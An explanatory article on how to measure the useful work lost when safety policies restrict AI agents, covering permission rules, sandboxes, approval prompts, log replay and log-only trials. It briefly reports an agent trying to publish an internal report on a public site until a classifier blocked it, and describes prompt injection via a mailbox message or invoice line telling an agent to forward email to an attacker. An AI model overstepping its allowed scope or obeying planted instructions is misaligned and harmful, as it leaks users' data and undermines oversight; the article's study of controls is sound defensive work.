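# Measuring the capability cost of safety restrictions on deployed AI agents

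## What restrictions are placed on AI agents, and what can they cost?

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task by using software tools to take a series of actions, such as reading files, running commands or sending email. Organisations that use agents usually restrict these actions, because models make mistakes and outsiders can trick them. A restriction that stops a harmful action can also stop a useful one, slow it down, or require someone to approve it. The capability cost of a restriction is the useful work that it prevents, makes worse, delays or makes more expensive. This cost is part of the alignment tax, which is the performance, money or time people give up to have a safer AI system.

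### How an agent acts, and where a policy can stop it

A language model on its own produces only text. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe the loop that turns it into an agent. A program sends the model the user's request and a description of the available tools. The model returns either an answer or a tool call, which is a structured request to use one tool with particular arguments, such as the recipient and text of an email. The program carries out the call, adds the result to the conversation and queries the model again, until the model produces a final answer. Because the program executes each tool call, it can also refuse to, so an operator can give it a policy, which is a set of rules for allowing each call, blocking it or sending it to a person.

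In an invented example, a company's finance department runs an agent that matches invoices to orders, chases missing paperwork and writes to suppliers about payments. Each month it handles 1,000 tasks and makes 20,000 tool calls. It completes 900 of the tasks correctly, a task completion rate of 90%. The agent can now email anyone, but its operator wants to forbid email to outside recipients who are not on an approved list.

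The operator restricts the agent because anyone who can put text in front of it can try to give it orders, an attack known as prompt injection. Costa and colleagues describe a malicious message in a user's mailbox with instructions for the agent to forward the top email to an attacker. An attacker could target the finance agent in the same way, with a line of text in a supplier's invoice.

An instruction to the agent such as "only email approved suppliers" is not a policy in this sense. Anthropic explains in its documentation for Claude Code, a programming agent, that instructions shape what the model attempts but don't change what the program permits. A policy has to be enforced outside the model, and Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, identify at least six places to do it: a guard beside the model, the program that runs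 the loop, a wrapper around a single tool, a gateway in front of the tool servers, the operating-system boundary around the agent's commands, and the service that finally receives the request. A check close to the model has more information about the task but is easier to evade than one close to the resource, where the only information available is often whose credentials were used to make the request.

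How rules combine also affects how much capability an agent loses. On Amazon's agent platform, according to AWS's *Policy authoring guide*, a call goes through only if some rule permits it and no rule forbids it, so an engine without rules refuses everything. The policy therefore blocks any legitimate action that the rule-writer forgot to permit. Claude Code applies its "deny" rules before its "ask" and "allow" rules, however specific each rule is. A ban on all commands for Amazon's cloud therefore also blocks a harmless command that lists stored files, even if another rule expressly allows it. That would be a false block, meaning that the rules blocked a legitimate and harmless tool call.

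### The main kinds of restriction

Most restrictions are based on least privilege, the principle that an agent should hold only the permissions its task needs. But agents usually receive every tool on every connected server for the whole session, according to *PRISM* (Luo, Shen and colleagues, 2026). One assistant in its tests had 47 tools, 21 of which could leak data or do something irreversible. Surapani and colleagues explain that developers grant broad access because an agent is valuable for its ability to improvise, which requires tools. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) adds that rules written in advance rarely cover everything an agent will legitimately need.

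The bluntest restriction is to remove a tool. AWS's *Common policy patterns* includes a rule that disables a refund tool and leaves the others working. In Claude Code, a rule that names a whole tool hides it from the model, so the model doesn't request it. The resulting loss of capability can be hard to see afterwards, because the logs contain no blocked calls.

A milder restriction limits the arguments an agent can pass to a tool. In an example from AWS, an agent may process refunds only below $500. The finance operator's plan also limits arguments. The agent keeps its email tool, but the policy checks each recipient against a list. A rule can also depend on earlier events in the session. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* mentions requiring an approval before a transfer, or keeping a running total under a budget.

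A sandbox restricts everything the agent runs. OpenAI (2026) uses one for its own engineers' work with Codex, its coding agent, to control where Codex can write files and whether it can reach the network. Codex can connect to expected internet destinations, is blocked from some others, and needs approval for unfamiliar ones. Sandboxes take upkeep because somebody has to configure each new capability, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*.

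When an action requires human approval, the agent pauses until a person says yes or no. Zhu and colleagues distinguish systems that require approval before every call, only before risky calls, once when the user connects an account, or never. In its manual mode, for example, Claude Code shows the user a command, such as one that runs a test suite, and waits for approval.

Automatic checks replace the human reviewer with software. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a classifier that examines tool calls and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. In one incident at the company, after a report failed to upload to an internal drive, the agent tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site, and the classifier blocked the attempt. After three blocked calls in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code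 goes back to asking the user.

Information-flow rules restrict an agent's actions according to the data involved. Costa and colleagues' system labels every piece of data by how secret and how trustworthy it is. Once text from an untrusted email has entered the conversation, the policy blocks consequential calls, such as sending email to an external address. Sample rules in *Environment Steering* (2026) similarly depend on where data came from, such as one that allows a transfer only to an account number that appears in a bill. A blanket rule against acting on untrusted text would badly impair the finance agent, because much of its job is reading and answering suppliers' messages. Costa and colleagues reduce this problem by storing untrusted text in variables that the model can pass along without reading.

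### Five parts of the cost

Most obviously, a restriction can make an agent fail its task. Luo and colleagues removed tools one at a time from an agent that had to find a failed software release in the logs and file a bug report. Without the tool for reading cloud files, the agent's success rate fell from 93% to 5%. Removing the command-line tool didn't change the success rate by more than noise, although 31% of the unrestricted runs had used it, because the agent could read copies of the logs by another route. How often an agent uses a tool is therefore a poor guide to how removing that tool will affect its success.

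Other tasks get finished, but less well. If the finance agent can't write to a new supplier, it might leave the payment notice as a draft or send it to a colleague, who has to forward it. Benchmarks tend not to measure this loss of quality. Luo and colleagues, for instance, score each run as a success or a failure, so a worse result that still passes counts as a full success.

Restrictions also take extra time and computing. A refused call wastes a turn, as Anthropic warns developers, and agents often repeat the call. In tests of *LEANGUARD* (2026), a guardrail built on formally verified rules, one small model made 271 blocked calls while attempting 141 distinct actions when refusals came without an explanation. Checks use time and computing even when nothing is wrong. Anthropic's classifier uses a few extra tokens, the units of text by which providers meter their models, on each call. Zhu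 and colleagues measured a delay of 1 to 6% from their permission system, which most operators would probably not notice.

Approving an agent's actions takes human work, and waiting for approval can be a bigger burden than giving it. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes a customer whose work across several code repositories used to stall on requests for folder access. *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (2026) collects accounts from users of OpenClaw, an agent that people run for themselves. One user had authorised a series of steps in advance, but the agent asked again anyway. Another never saw the approval dialogs and kept a browser window open to authorise each step by hand. Time spent on approvals doesn't necessarily mean that people scrutinise the requests. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 for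 *Let the Agent Do It?*, and they warn that a run of approvals may reflect fatigue more than any settled preference.

Finally, people may stop giving the agent certain tasks. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) opens with a Reddit user who watches over most of an agent's actions and finds that the work takes "several times longer than just doing it myself". That user was complaining about an agent that strayed from its instructions, not about a restriction. But a person who has to answer constant prompts also loses time, and may well decide that it is faster to do the task themselves.

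Withheld tasks are hard to measure because they drop out of the statistics. Suppose the finance staff learn that the agent can no longer write to new suppliers, and they take back 50 tasks a month that it used to complete. Its completion rate falls only from 90% (900 of 1,000 tasks) to 89.5% (850 of 950). An operator who watched only the rate would see a drop of half a percentage point and miss that the agent now completes 50 fewer tasks a month for the department.

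### A difference between two outcomes

All five parts have the same structure. Each is a difference between what happens without the restriction and what happens with it, on the same work:

capability cost = outcome without the restriction − outcome with the restriction

The subtraction is reversed for delay, computing and approval time, where more is worse. For completed tasks, let *L* be the number of the finance agent's 1,000 tasks that succeed only without the email rule, and *G* the number that succeed only with it. The net loss is *L* − *G* tasks, or (*L* − *G*)/1,000 as a share of the month's work. Tasks that would succeed under both policies or fail under both don't affect the result. *G* can be greater than zero. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that in a few cases additional tools lower an agent's success rate, because it has more ways to choose wrongly. Only useful work counts, so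 it is not a loss if the rule stops the agent from sending bank details to a fraudster.

In live operation, an agent handles each task only once, so the operator sees the outcome with a restriction or without it, but not both. If a policy blocks an email about an invoice, the operator doesn't learn whether the task would have succeeded had the email gone through, or, if the email is allowed, whether the agent would have found another way without it. The operator has to estimate the missing outcome, which is called a counterfactual.

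Luo and colleagues come closer than most to observing how an agent performs both with and without a tool. They define a tool's necessity for a task as the probability of success with the tool minus the probability without it, keeping the other tools the same. They estimate each probability by running the task in a simulated environment that resets between runs. A finance department can't repeat its work this way because it can't reset its dealings with suppliers. The simulations are also simpler than real work, and Luo and colleagues caution that their estimates of what an agent can still do may be optimistic in deployment.

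Even with a perfect reset, results would still vary by chance, because the same model can take a different path on a second attempt. The *LEANGUARD* tests compared two versions of one guardrail that differed only in whether a refusal came with an explanation. With one of the models, 43 tasks succeeded only under the version without explanations. In 35 of those, the guardrail refused nothing during the failed run, so the explanations could not have caused the failure.

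Simple comparisons can mislead because they mix a restriction's effect with other differences. If the finance agent completes 900 tasks again in the month after the rule is introduced, the rule may have had no effect on its output, or easier tasks that month may have hidden a loss. Comparing groups of users has a similar weakness. Anthropic reports that, among its business customers, people who use the automatic check ship about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to a codebase). The difference may come partly from fewer interruptions and partly from the kind of developer who adopts a new mode early, and the two effects can't be separated from this figure alone.

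Counting blocked calls is easier, and operators such as OpenAI do it, using Codex logs to see how often the network sandbox blocks or prompts. But the count is an unreliable measure of lost capability, because the log entry looks much the same whether a block stops an attack, wastes one of the agent's steps, or makes a whole task fail.

So the cost often goes unmeasured, and the operator hears about it through complaints. A clerk writes that the agent couldn't send a payment notice to a new supplier; a manager asks why staff are doing the agent's work again. Nobody writes in about the leaks that the email rule prevented. Without an estimate, the operator can't tell whether the rule prevents five tasks a month or a hundred, and may drop it without weighing its benefits against the lost work. Before that happens, users may also resort to a bypass, which means working around a restriction or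 switching it off without a decision by those responsible for it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) describes people who turn off approval prompts to avoid answering hundreds in a session. Surapani and colleagues want developers of least-privilege systems to report false denials, user burden and delay alongside the attacks those systems prevent. The finance operator can start more modestly by checking which of last month's 20,000 tool calls the new rule would have stopped.

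## Which actions would a tighter policy block?

Change-impact analysis means working out which decisions a new policy would change, before the policy takes effect. Xiang, Mugnier and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Access-Control Configuration Changes for Web Applications*, define the impact of a change in terms of requests. A request is a triple (*s*, *o*, *a*), in which a subject *s*, such as a user, asks to perform an action *a*, such as reading, on an object *o*, such as a file. The impact is the set of requests for which the old and new policies give different results:

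Δ = {(*s*, *o*, *a*) : old(*s*, *o*, *a*) ≠ new(*s*, *o*, *a*)}

Each request in Δ is a decision flip. In the finance example, the subject is the agent, the action is sending an email and the object is the recipient's address. An email to a supplier not on the approved list is a flip, because the old policy allows it and the new one blocks it. Both policies allow an email to a colleague, so that request is not a flip.

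A change from allowing a call to requiring a person's approval is also a flip. It causes a delay and takes up someone's attention, whereas a denial might prevent the task from being completed.

The set Δ doesn't show how much work is at stake. A request that the agent makes every hour counts once, and so does a request that it will never make. To estimate the number of blocked calls, the operator also needs the frequency *n*(*x*) with which the agent makes each request *x*:

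blocked calls per month = sum of *n*(*x*) over all requests *x* in Δ that the new policy blocks

An operator can find Δ by comparing the texts of the two policies. The frequencies come from recorded requests, so they cover only requests that somebody has already made.

### Comparing the policies themselves

*Verification and Change-Impact Analysis of Access-Control Policies* (Fisler, Krishnamurthi and colleagues, 2005) presents Margrave, a program that compares two policies without any record of past use. Margrave first turns each policy into a decision diagram, a branching series of yes-or-no questions that ends in a result. For a university's policy on grades, the questions include whether the person is a student, whether the person is on the faculty, and whether the action is to assign a grade. The result can be "permit", "deny" or "not applicable" (no rule covers the request). Margrave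 merges identical branches and drops questions that don't affect the result, so the diagram is usually far smaller than a full list of cases.

To compare two policies, the program follows both diagrams at once, with the questions in the same order, and labels each endpoint with a pair of results, such as "permit to deny". A fourth result marks combinations the user has declared impossible, such as one person being both faculty and student. With four possible results under each policy, there are sixteen pairs, and the two results differ in twelve of them.

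In the paper's main example, faculty may assign and view two kinds of grade, internal and external, and students may receive external grades. An administrator then adds teaching assistants to the policy and carelessly gives them the same rights as faculty. Margrave lists eight changes, all from "not applicable" to "permit". One of them reads:

`00101001 N->P`

Each digit stands for one attribute, and a 1 means that the request has it. Here the 1s stand for external grades, assigning, and the role of teaching assistant. The list has eight lines because there are two kinds of grade, two actions (assigning and viewing), and teaching assistants who may or may not also be students. Four of the lines involve external grades, for which faculty are supposed to take final responsibility. Brown University's *The impact of adding TAs*, a tutorial for the program, points out that an attentive administrator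 would notice those four lines even if they had never written down a requirement about external grades. Correcting the mistake tightens the policy, and comparing the faulty policy with the corrected one would show that teaching assistants lose those four permissions.

This method covers every request that the policy language can express, including requests that nobody has ever made. Fisler and colleagues also tried Margrave on the policy of a working program for managing academic conferences. The policy had 50 yes-or-no attributes, which allow more than a million billion combinations, and Margrave computed the difference between two versions of it in 2 milliseconds. However, Margrave supports only part of the policy language and does not handle complex conditions.

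AWS now offers a similar comparison for agents. Its agent platform uses a policy language called Cedar. *How We Built Cedar* (2024) explains that the language's designers made sure a program could translate any Cedar policy into formal logic. A solver then searches for a request that one set of policies allows and the other doesn't. If it proves that no such request exists, the two sets are equivalent. *AutoCedar* (2026) notes that ordinary tests can't establish equivalence because they compare policies only on a finite list of requests.

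Such comparisons are useful because people misread policies. In AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis*, a developer splits one long rule for a photo-sharing service into three shorter ones that appear to mean the same. The comparison shows that the new set is less permissive, because a ban on access to private photos now applies to their owners as well. An edit can also loosen a policy while seeming to tighten it. In AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*, an agent may apply bulk discounts unless the order includes limited-edition products. Somebody then adds a condition that limits this exception to orders of more than 200 items. The new rule allows a discount on 73 limited-edition items, which the old rule blocked.

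For the finance operator, a comparison would confirm what the operator already knew, that the agent can no longer email outside addresses that are not on the list. It would be more useful if it also showed an unintended effect, such as the rule as written blocking email to the company's own staff. But the result would be the same whether the agent emails unlisted suppliers fifty times a day or never, so it can't help the operator decide whether the lost capability is acceptable.

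### Replaying recorded requests

Log replay means running recorded requests through a proposed policy to find decision flips. Cloud providers and large companies already use it for the permissions of employees and software services. Google Cloud's *Policy Simulator for allow policies* describes a tool for customers who want to change who may use their cloud resources. The customer submits the proposed policy, and the simulator then does four things:

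1. It retrieves the access attempts logged over the last 90 days.
2. It runs each attempt through the current policy.
3. It runs each attempt again through the proposed policy.
4. It compares the two results and lists the attempts for which they differ.

The second step is necessary because the log records whether each attempt succeeded under the policy in force that day, and the policy may have changed since. Comparing the proposal with those old decisions would count the effects of earlier edits as effects of the proposal.

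A lost permission appears in the report as "access revoked". The label "access potentially revoked" means that the simulator could evaluate only one of the two policies, for example because the other contains a condition, which the simulator doesn't support. The simulator covers only some kinds of resource, and it lists the affected permissions that it could not simulate. An empty list of revoked permissions is therefore reassuring only if the lists of unknowns and errors are empty too.

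The simulator also fails if the project or organisation has more than 5,000 access logs from the 90 days. The command-line version replays only the most recent 1,000 logs, according to Google Cloud's *gcloud iam simulator replay-recent-access*. The finance agent makes 20,000 tool calls a month, so its latest 1,000 calls would cover only about a day and a half.

Uber built its own simulator after an accidental policy change on one service left Uber Eats customers unable to modify their orders. The company already introduced policy changes in stages, but a faulty policy could still get through if the traffic during the rollout didn't trigger the problem. About 10% of the policy changes that Uber's employees make by hand remove permissions, and the simulator runs automatically on each of these. It replays 90 days of records for access between whole services and 30 days for access to particular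 functions within them. Like Google's tool, it runs each record through two engines, one with the current policies and one with the proposed change. The author of the change can see the result in about 30 seconds, and the approver sees the same report.

To be that fast, Uber's simulator discards most of the information in its detailed logs. It records each distinct combination of actor, action and resource once, but not how often it occurred. Similarly, the results of Google's simulator give the latest date on which each kind of access appeared in the logs, according to Google Cloud's technical reference. This is enough to warn an engineer that a change would cut off a service somebody still uses. To estimate capability cost, an operator needs every record, because one changed decision may represent a single email or thousands. Some tools for agents can already use every record. Aegis, a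 small open-source program, replays each action in an agent's audit log against a current and a proposed policy.

### Rare requests and unweighted ones

Xiang and colleagues measured how much of a policy's effect replay finds for websites, using a tool called ACtests. The tool creates a temporary copy of a web application that can read the real data but can't alter it. To save time, it removes the slow work that the application does after checking permissions. It then sends the same requests to the application under the old and new settings and records which results differ.

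ACtests either replays requests from the site's access logs or synthesises them by combining every user, resource and action on lists that the administrator supplies. Xiang and colleagues took settings, data and logs from five real systems and randomly changed access to a tenth of the available resources. They then counted how many of these changes ACtests detected with each source of requests.

| System | Injected changes | Found by replaying logs | Found by synthesised requests |
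|---|---|---|---|
| Part of Wikipedia | 930 | 739 (80%) | 930 (100%) |
| University course site | 303 | 242 (80%) | 303 (100%) |
| Research centre site | 710 | 106 (15%) | 710 (100%) |
| Research group site | 178 | 19 (11%) | 178 (100%) |
| Company web proxy | 4,861 | 0 (0%) | 4,861 (100%) |

Log coverage explains most of the variation. Wikipedia's logs went back 18 years, the course site's covered a year, and the company's covered 1.4 days. Replay found none of the company's 4,861 changes. The two research sites had many old pages that didn't appear in their logs.

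A short log can easily miss rare requests. If a request arrives at random, on average λ times a month, the probability that a log of *T* months contains no example of it is e^(−λ*T*). For instance, if the finance agent emails a certain supplier once every three months on average, a one-month log has about a 72% chance of containing no email to that supplier, and a three-month log has a 37% chance. When requests are tied to the calendar, a log from the wrong months is certain to miss them. If the agent writes to the auditors only in January, a log from June won't include those emails.

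These percentages may understate how useful replay is for measuring lost work. Xiang and colleagues gave every changed resource equal weight because they wanted to find security holes, and a confidential page that nobody has visited yet is as serious a hole as a popular one. But the changes that replay missed concerned requests that nobody had made during the logged period, so blocking them would have disrupted little work in that time. The rare requests that should worry an operator are those that matter a great deal when they occur, such as an urgent email to a bank about a payment sent to the wrong account.

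Synthesised requests have the opposite weakness, because each combination appears once, however often anyone uses it. If the finance agent's files contain the addresses of 2,000 suppliers and 300 are on the approved list, a synthesised test would flag the other 1,700, or 85%. But the rule might block only a small share of the agent's calls if most of its correspondence is with the approved 300. Synthesised requests also depend on the administrator's lists, so a resource the administrator forgot to list goes untested.

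An operator can use synthesised requests (or a comparison of the policies) to find everything that could change, and the log to estimate how often those changes would come up. Running the new policy on live traffic without enforcing it would also cover requests missing from last month's log.

### Why agents are harder to test than websites

The triple of subject, object and action fits a website well because the site has a limited number of pages, and a visitor either may or may not read each one. But the arguments of a tool call can include a whole email or a shell command, a line of text that tells the operating system what to do. Shivakumar, Priya and Gao (2026), in *Agenra*, a policy language for agents, note that the arguments can be any structured data. Any guarantee about a policy change must therefore cover content that nobody can list in advance. For example, an operator can synthesise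 a request for every supplier's address, but not for every email the agent might write.

Shell commands raise a further difficulty because different commands can do the same thing. If a rule blocks the standard command for deleting files, replay will find every recorded call that used it but miss those in which the agent deleted files with a short program of its own. The number of flips then measures how often the agent used the blocked command, which may be quite different from how often it needed to delete a file.

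The same call can also be right in one task and wrong in another. *MetaPermit* (2026) gives an example in which a user asks an agent to return a friend's overpayment for dinner. The policy allows the tool for sending money because the task requires it, but only if the arguments fit the user's request, so it denies a payment to another account. To replay such a rule, the operator needs a record of the user's request as well as the call.

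*Controlled Autonomy for Agentic AI* (2026) shows that the resulting false blocks can be limited to a few kinds of action. It replayed model solutions from AgentDojo, a set of simulated office tasks, through a policy that checks where data is going and whether an action fits the user's request. The policy allowed every call in 91 of 97 tasks. Five of the other six were messaging tasks in which the agent had to invite somebody whose email address it had read on a web page. The policy blocked the invitation because the address was in neither the user's request nor the company directory. In the remaining task, the user asked to edit a scheduled payment in words that the policy didn't recognise. A log that recorded only actor, action and resource would not have revealed either problem.

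An operator can therefore test a policy later only if it has recorded the data that the policy's rules use. The service in *No Decision Without a Record* (2026) saves the input, the result of every rule, and the policy version for each tool call it checks. The finance operator's email rule depends on the recipient's address. If the operator logs only that the agent used its email tool, it can count the emails but can't tell which ones the rule would block.

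Replay is simplest when the policy always gives the same result for the same recorded input. An approved list does this, but a check that relies on another AI model may not. One way to avoid this problem is to use the model only in advance. The system in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) has a model label each tool once, based on its name, its description and the kinds of input it accepts. The system then stores the labels and applies fixed rules to them, which an operator could easily replay. But the labels don't reflect the arguments of a particular call, so the system would treat an email to a colleague and an email to a stranger alike.

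Some policies also change state as the agent works, for example by limiting how many times it may do something. Shivakumar and colleagues show that with such a policy, even a more generous permission can block useful work. Suppose an agent may delete file B once and file A once, and the system checks those permissions in that order. The agent can delete A and then B. If somebody widens the first permission to cover either file, deleting A uses up that permission, because the system checks it first. The remaining permission covers only A, so the agent can't delete B.

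Comparing the policies one request at a time would miss this, because the agent could still delete either file first. The comparison has to cover whole sequences of calls. Shivakumar and colleagues wrote 51 policy revisions to test a checker that works on sequences. It certified all 21 revisions that preserved every legitimate workflow and none of the 30 that broke at least one. The checker's guarantee assumes that the agent makes one call at a time and that its tools return the same results under both policies.

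The most serious problem is that an agent reacts to being blocked. The log shows what the agent did after its email was sent, so if the new policy refuses that email, the rest of the log is no longer a reliable guide to what the agent would do. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AGENT-RISK*, therefore replay each task only up to the first call that the two policies decide differently. They tested two safety checks of different strictness on 7,200 recorded runs of a command-line agent. The checks would have intervened at least once in 14% and 41% of the runs, but the log alone could not show what would have happened next. *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026) likewise compares four policies on an identical request and leaves out the agent's response to a denial.

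An agent that knows about a new rule may act differently even before the rule first blocks it. When Zhao and colleagues announced a check in the agent's instructions, the share of aborted runs was higher than replay had predicted from logs without the announcement. Replay is therefore likely to be less accurate when the operator plans to tell the agent about a restriction.

Replay also works better for testing stricter policies than looser ones, because a log from a strict policy can't show what the agent would have done with more freedom. Zhao and colleagues advise operators to keep logs from the most permissive policy that is safe and to replay stricter ones against them. The finance operator should therefore save the current records before introducing the email rule. Otherwise it will have little to test against if it later wants to know what relaxing the rule would restore.

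### From blocked calls to affected tasks

The finance operator has kept a full month of records, including every recipient. It runs all 20,000 tool calls through the policy with and without the email rule, and finds that the rule would block 600 calls (3%). These calls occur in 150 of the month's 1,000 tasks (15%).

Both figures are correct. They differ because a task takes 20 calls on average, and a single blocked call is enough to put the whole task at risk. If every task had exactly 20 calls, the 600 blocked calls, 3% of the total, could fall in as few as 30 tasks (3%), with every call in them blocked, or as many as 600 (60%), with one blocked call in each. An operator who reports only the share of calls may greatly understate the restriction's effect on tasks.

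Test data show a similar gap between the share of calls denied and the share of runs with a denial. Liu (2026), in *From Tool Connection to Execution Control*, checked recorded AgentDojo runs against a rule that let agents change data only in the ways the benchmark's model solutions do. The rule denied 241 of 3,299 calls (7%), spread across 110 of 655 runs (17%). The runs repeat the same tasks, and some contain planted attacks, so these figures are not an estimate for ordinary work. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) likewise gives separate figures for the share of harmless calls that its checks flag and the share of harmless tasks with at least one flag.

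Blocks can be concentrated in a few tasks. *Permission Denied* (2026) ran coding agents in an environment with strict security settings, and about a third of the runs (675 of 2,051) met at least one block. Five of the 88 tasks with complete records accounted for half of all blocked actions. Runs that hit the network restriction recorded 10.5 network denials on average, mostly because the agents kept trying. The finance agent's log contains no such retries because it comes from a month in which the emails went through. If the agent tries again after a refusal, the number of blocked calls under the real rule could be well above 600.

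The operator can learn more by grouping the 600 calls than by counting them. ACtests groups flips that share an attribute, such as a folder, so that administrators don't have to inspect each request. The finance operator could group the blocked emails by recipient. If most of them go to a few regular suppliers, somebody probably left those suppliers off the list by mistake, and adding them would remove most of the flips before the rule takes effect. If each email goes to a new supplier, no list drawn up in advance will solve the problem.

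Even when we can't reliably predict what happens after a block, replay gives an upper limit on the loss. The other 850 tasks contain no flips, so they should turn out as before, provided that nothing else changes and the agent doesn't behave differently because it knows about the rule. The agent completed 900 tasks correctly last month. At worst, those included all 150 affected tasks and all 150 would now fail, leaving 750 successes and a completion rate of 75%. The loss will be smaller if the agent can finish some of the 150 another way.

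## What does a trial without enforcement reveal?

Log replay covers only requests that the agent has already made. To test a policy on current work, an operator can run it in log-only mode, where the policy engine evaluates live requests and records its decisions without enforcing them, so the trial blocks no useful work. The operator also doesn't depend on the details saved in an earlier log, because the engine evaluates each request as the agent makes it.

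### Active and log-only policies

Amazon's agent platform, AgentCore, has a log-only mode for individual policies. As AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) explains, a gateway between the agent and its tools intercepts each request, and a policy engine checks it before the gateway lets it through. According to AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode*, the engine evaluates every policy, whether active or log-only, on each request, but only the active policies count towards the decision that the gateway enforces. For each log-only policy, the engine then works out whether activating that policy would have changed the decision and, if so, adds one to its count of decision flips.

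The engine separately counts matches, which are requests that meet a log-only policy's conditions. A match isn't always a flip. If the finance agent tries to email an unlisted supplier a file that an active policy already blocks, the email rule matches but doesn't flip the outcome. An operator who counted every match as lost work would overstate how much work the rule prevents.

The count also depends on how the operator writes the restriction. AgentCore refuses any call that no policy permits, so the finance operator could either add a policy that forbids email to unlisted recipients or replace the agent's broad permission to send email with a narrower one. Log-only mode works well for the added ban. But if the operator puts the narrower permission in log-only mode while the broad one is active, the broad one still permits every email and the count stays at zero. Blocks would start only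 when the operator removed the broad permission.

The whole engine also has a log-only setting, which overrides the settings of individual policies. An operator who used it to test one rule would suspend enforcement of every other rule during the trial.

### Choosing a threshold and switching the rule on

Checking whether a recipient is on an approved list gives a yes-or-no answer, but some other checks produce a score. Since June 2026, according to AWS's *Release notes for Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026), AgentCore policies can include checks for prompt injection, harmful content and sensitive data. These checks give a request a confidence score, and the policy blocks the request if the score is above a threshold. Lowering the threshold stops more attacks but also blocks more legitimate requests.

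AWS recommends starting in log-only mode with a plausible threshold, such as 0.7, and collecting scores from real traffic for days or weeks. An operator with requests labelled as harmless or malicious can then calculate the precision (the share of blocked requests that are malicious) and recall (the share of malicious requests that the policy blocks) for each possible threshold. An operator without labels can sample requests with high, middle and low scores and classify them by hand.

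Suppose a threshold of 0.9 would block 40 of the finance agent's calls in a month, of which 30 are attacks and 10 are harmless. A threshold of 0.65 would block 200, of which 40 are attacks and 160 are harmless. Lowering the threshold would stop 10 more attacks and cause 150 more false blocks. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much damage an attack could do, which the scores don't measure.

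AWS's instructions are ambiguous about which scores the operator will see. AWS says the engine records a score for every request, but defines the metric as the score for requests that match the policy. If only matches count, a trial with a threshold of 0.7 would record nothing below 0.7, so a low threshold is safer during the trial.

The operator promotes a log-only policy by changing its mode to active, which takes effect within a few seconds. Demoting it is just as quick, and the engine then goes back to recording what the policy would have done. In AWS's example, however, the command that activates the policy also lowers its threshold from 0.7 to 0.65. The flips counted at 0.7 don't include requests that scored between the two values, so the operator would be enforcing a stricter rule than the one it tried. It would be better to change the threshold first and run the trial a little longer.

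### Trials that never lead to enforcement

Websites have used a similar method for more than a decade. A site can send browsers a Content Security Policy, which lists the sources from which its pages may load scripts and other content. In report-only mode, the browser reports violations but blocks nothing. Roth, Barron and colleagues (2020) traced the outcomes of these trials in *Complex Security Policy?*, using archived records of 10,000 popular sites from 2012 to 2018. Of the 449 sites that tested content restrictions in report-only mode, 130 (29%) later enforced such restrictions. Another 86 enforced a policy only for easier purposes, such as requiring encrypted connections, and 233 enforced nothing.

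Even a long trial did not guarantee success. Airbnb tested a policy for almost six months before enforcing it on 1 May 2015, then switched it off on 9 May after three more changes. It didn't have a lasting policy that limited scripts to named sites until March 2018. ResearchGate, a network for scientists, made 29 attempts at a working policy before going from enforcement back to report-only mode in September 2018. It abandoned the policy that November.

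Some of the trials that ended without enforcement were still useful. As Roth and colleagues point out, those sites could learn that a policy would break their pages without enforcing it. But they also didn't get the protection they wanted.

Email shows a similar pattern. The DMARC standard lets the owner of a domain tell other mail servers what to do with messages falsely sent in its name. According to Report URI's *10 years of watching the web*, 398,597 popular sites had a DMARC record in June 2026, and 51% of these records were set only to monitor. Report URI sells monitoring tools, and we can't tell from a single snapshot whether a trial was abandoned or began last week.

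Neither figure comes from AI agents, but operators can just as easily leave an agent's policy in log-only mode, because nobody complains about a rule that blocks nothing. Before the trial starts, the operator should decide when it will end and how many flips are acceptable.

### How much does a count of zero prove?

The finance operator is also considering a rule that would stop the agent from exporting the full payment ledger. The operator runs the rule in log-only mode for a month, and it flips none of the 20,000 calls, so it would have affected none of the 1,000 tasks. AWS calls the flip count the key signal for promotion and says that "a sustained zero means promoting the policy will not block current traffic". That is true of the traffic in the trial, but the operator wants to know whether the rule would block calls in future months.

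Let *p* be the probability that the rule would block something in any given task. If the tasks are independent and *p* is the same for all of them, the probability of seeing no flips in *n* tasks is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find an upper bound for *p*, we look for the value at which a count of zero would occur only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The statistician Hanley published this "rule of three" in 1983. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends it to surgeons, who might otherwise conclude that a technique is safe because no patient has been harmed.

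For 1,000 tasks, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of 0.3%, or three affected tasks a month. Tasks are a safer unit than the 20,000 calls, for which the same formula gives 0.015%. O'Reilly's *Case Summary*, from a statistics textbook, explains that the rule of three requires independent events with a constant probability, and calls within a task are related. If a task has nothing to do with the ledger, none of its 20 calls is likely to be an export, so the operator learns little more from checking all 20 than from checking the task once. If a task does need the ledger, the agent may export it several times. The month therefore provides roughly 1,000 separate chances to see the export rule get in the way.

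Using calls as the unit can make the forecast much too low. At 20,000 calls a month, a bound of 0.015% gives three blocked calls. But if an affected task typically contains ten exports, three affected tasks would produce thirty blocked calls.

Even tasks may not be fully independent. If the month's 1,000 tasks concern only 250 suppliers, and whether a task needs the ledger depends mainly on the supplier, the number of independent cases is closer to 250 and the bound is about 1.2%.

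The formula also gives the length of trial needed. For a bound of 0.1%, the operator needs 3,000 tasks without a flip, which takes three months. A bound of 0.01% requires 30,000 tasks, or two and a half years. If a single wrong block could be disastrous, a long enough trial is impractical, and the operator would do better to ask the staff when the agent might need the ledger.

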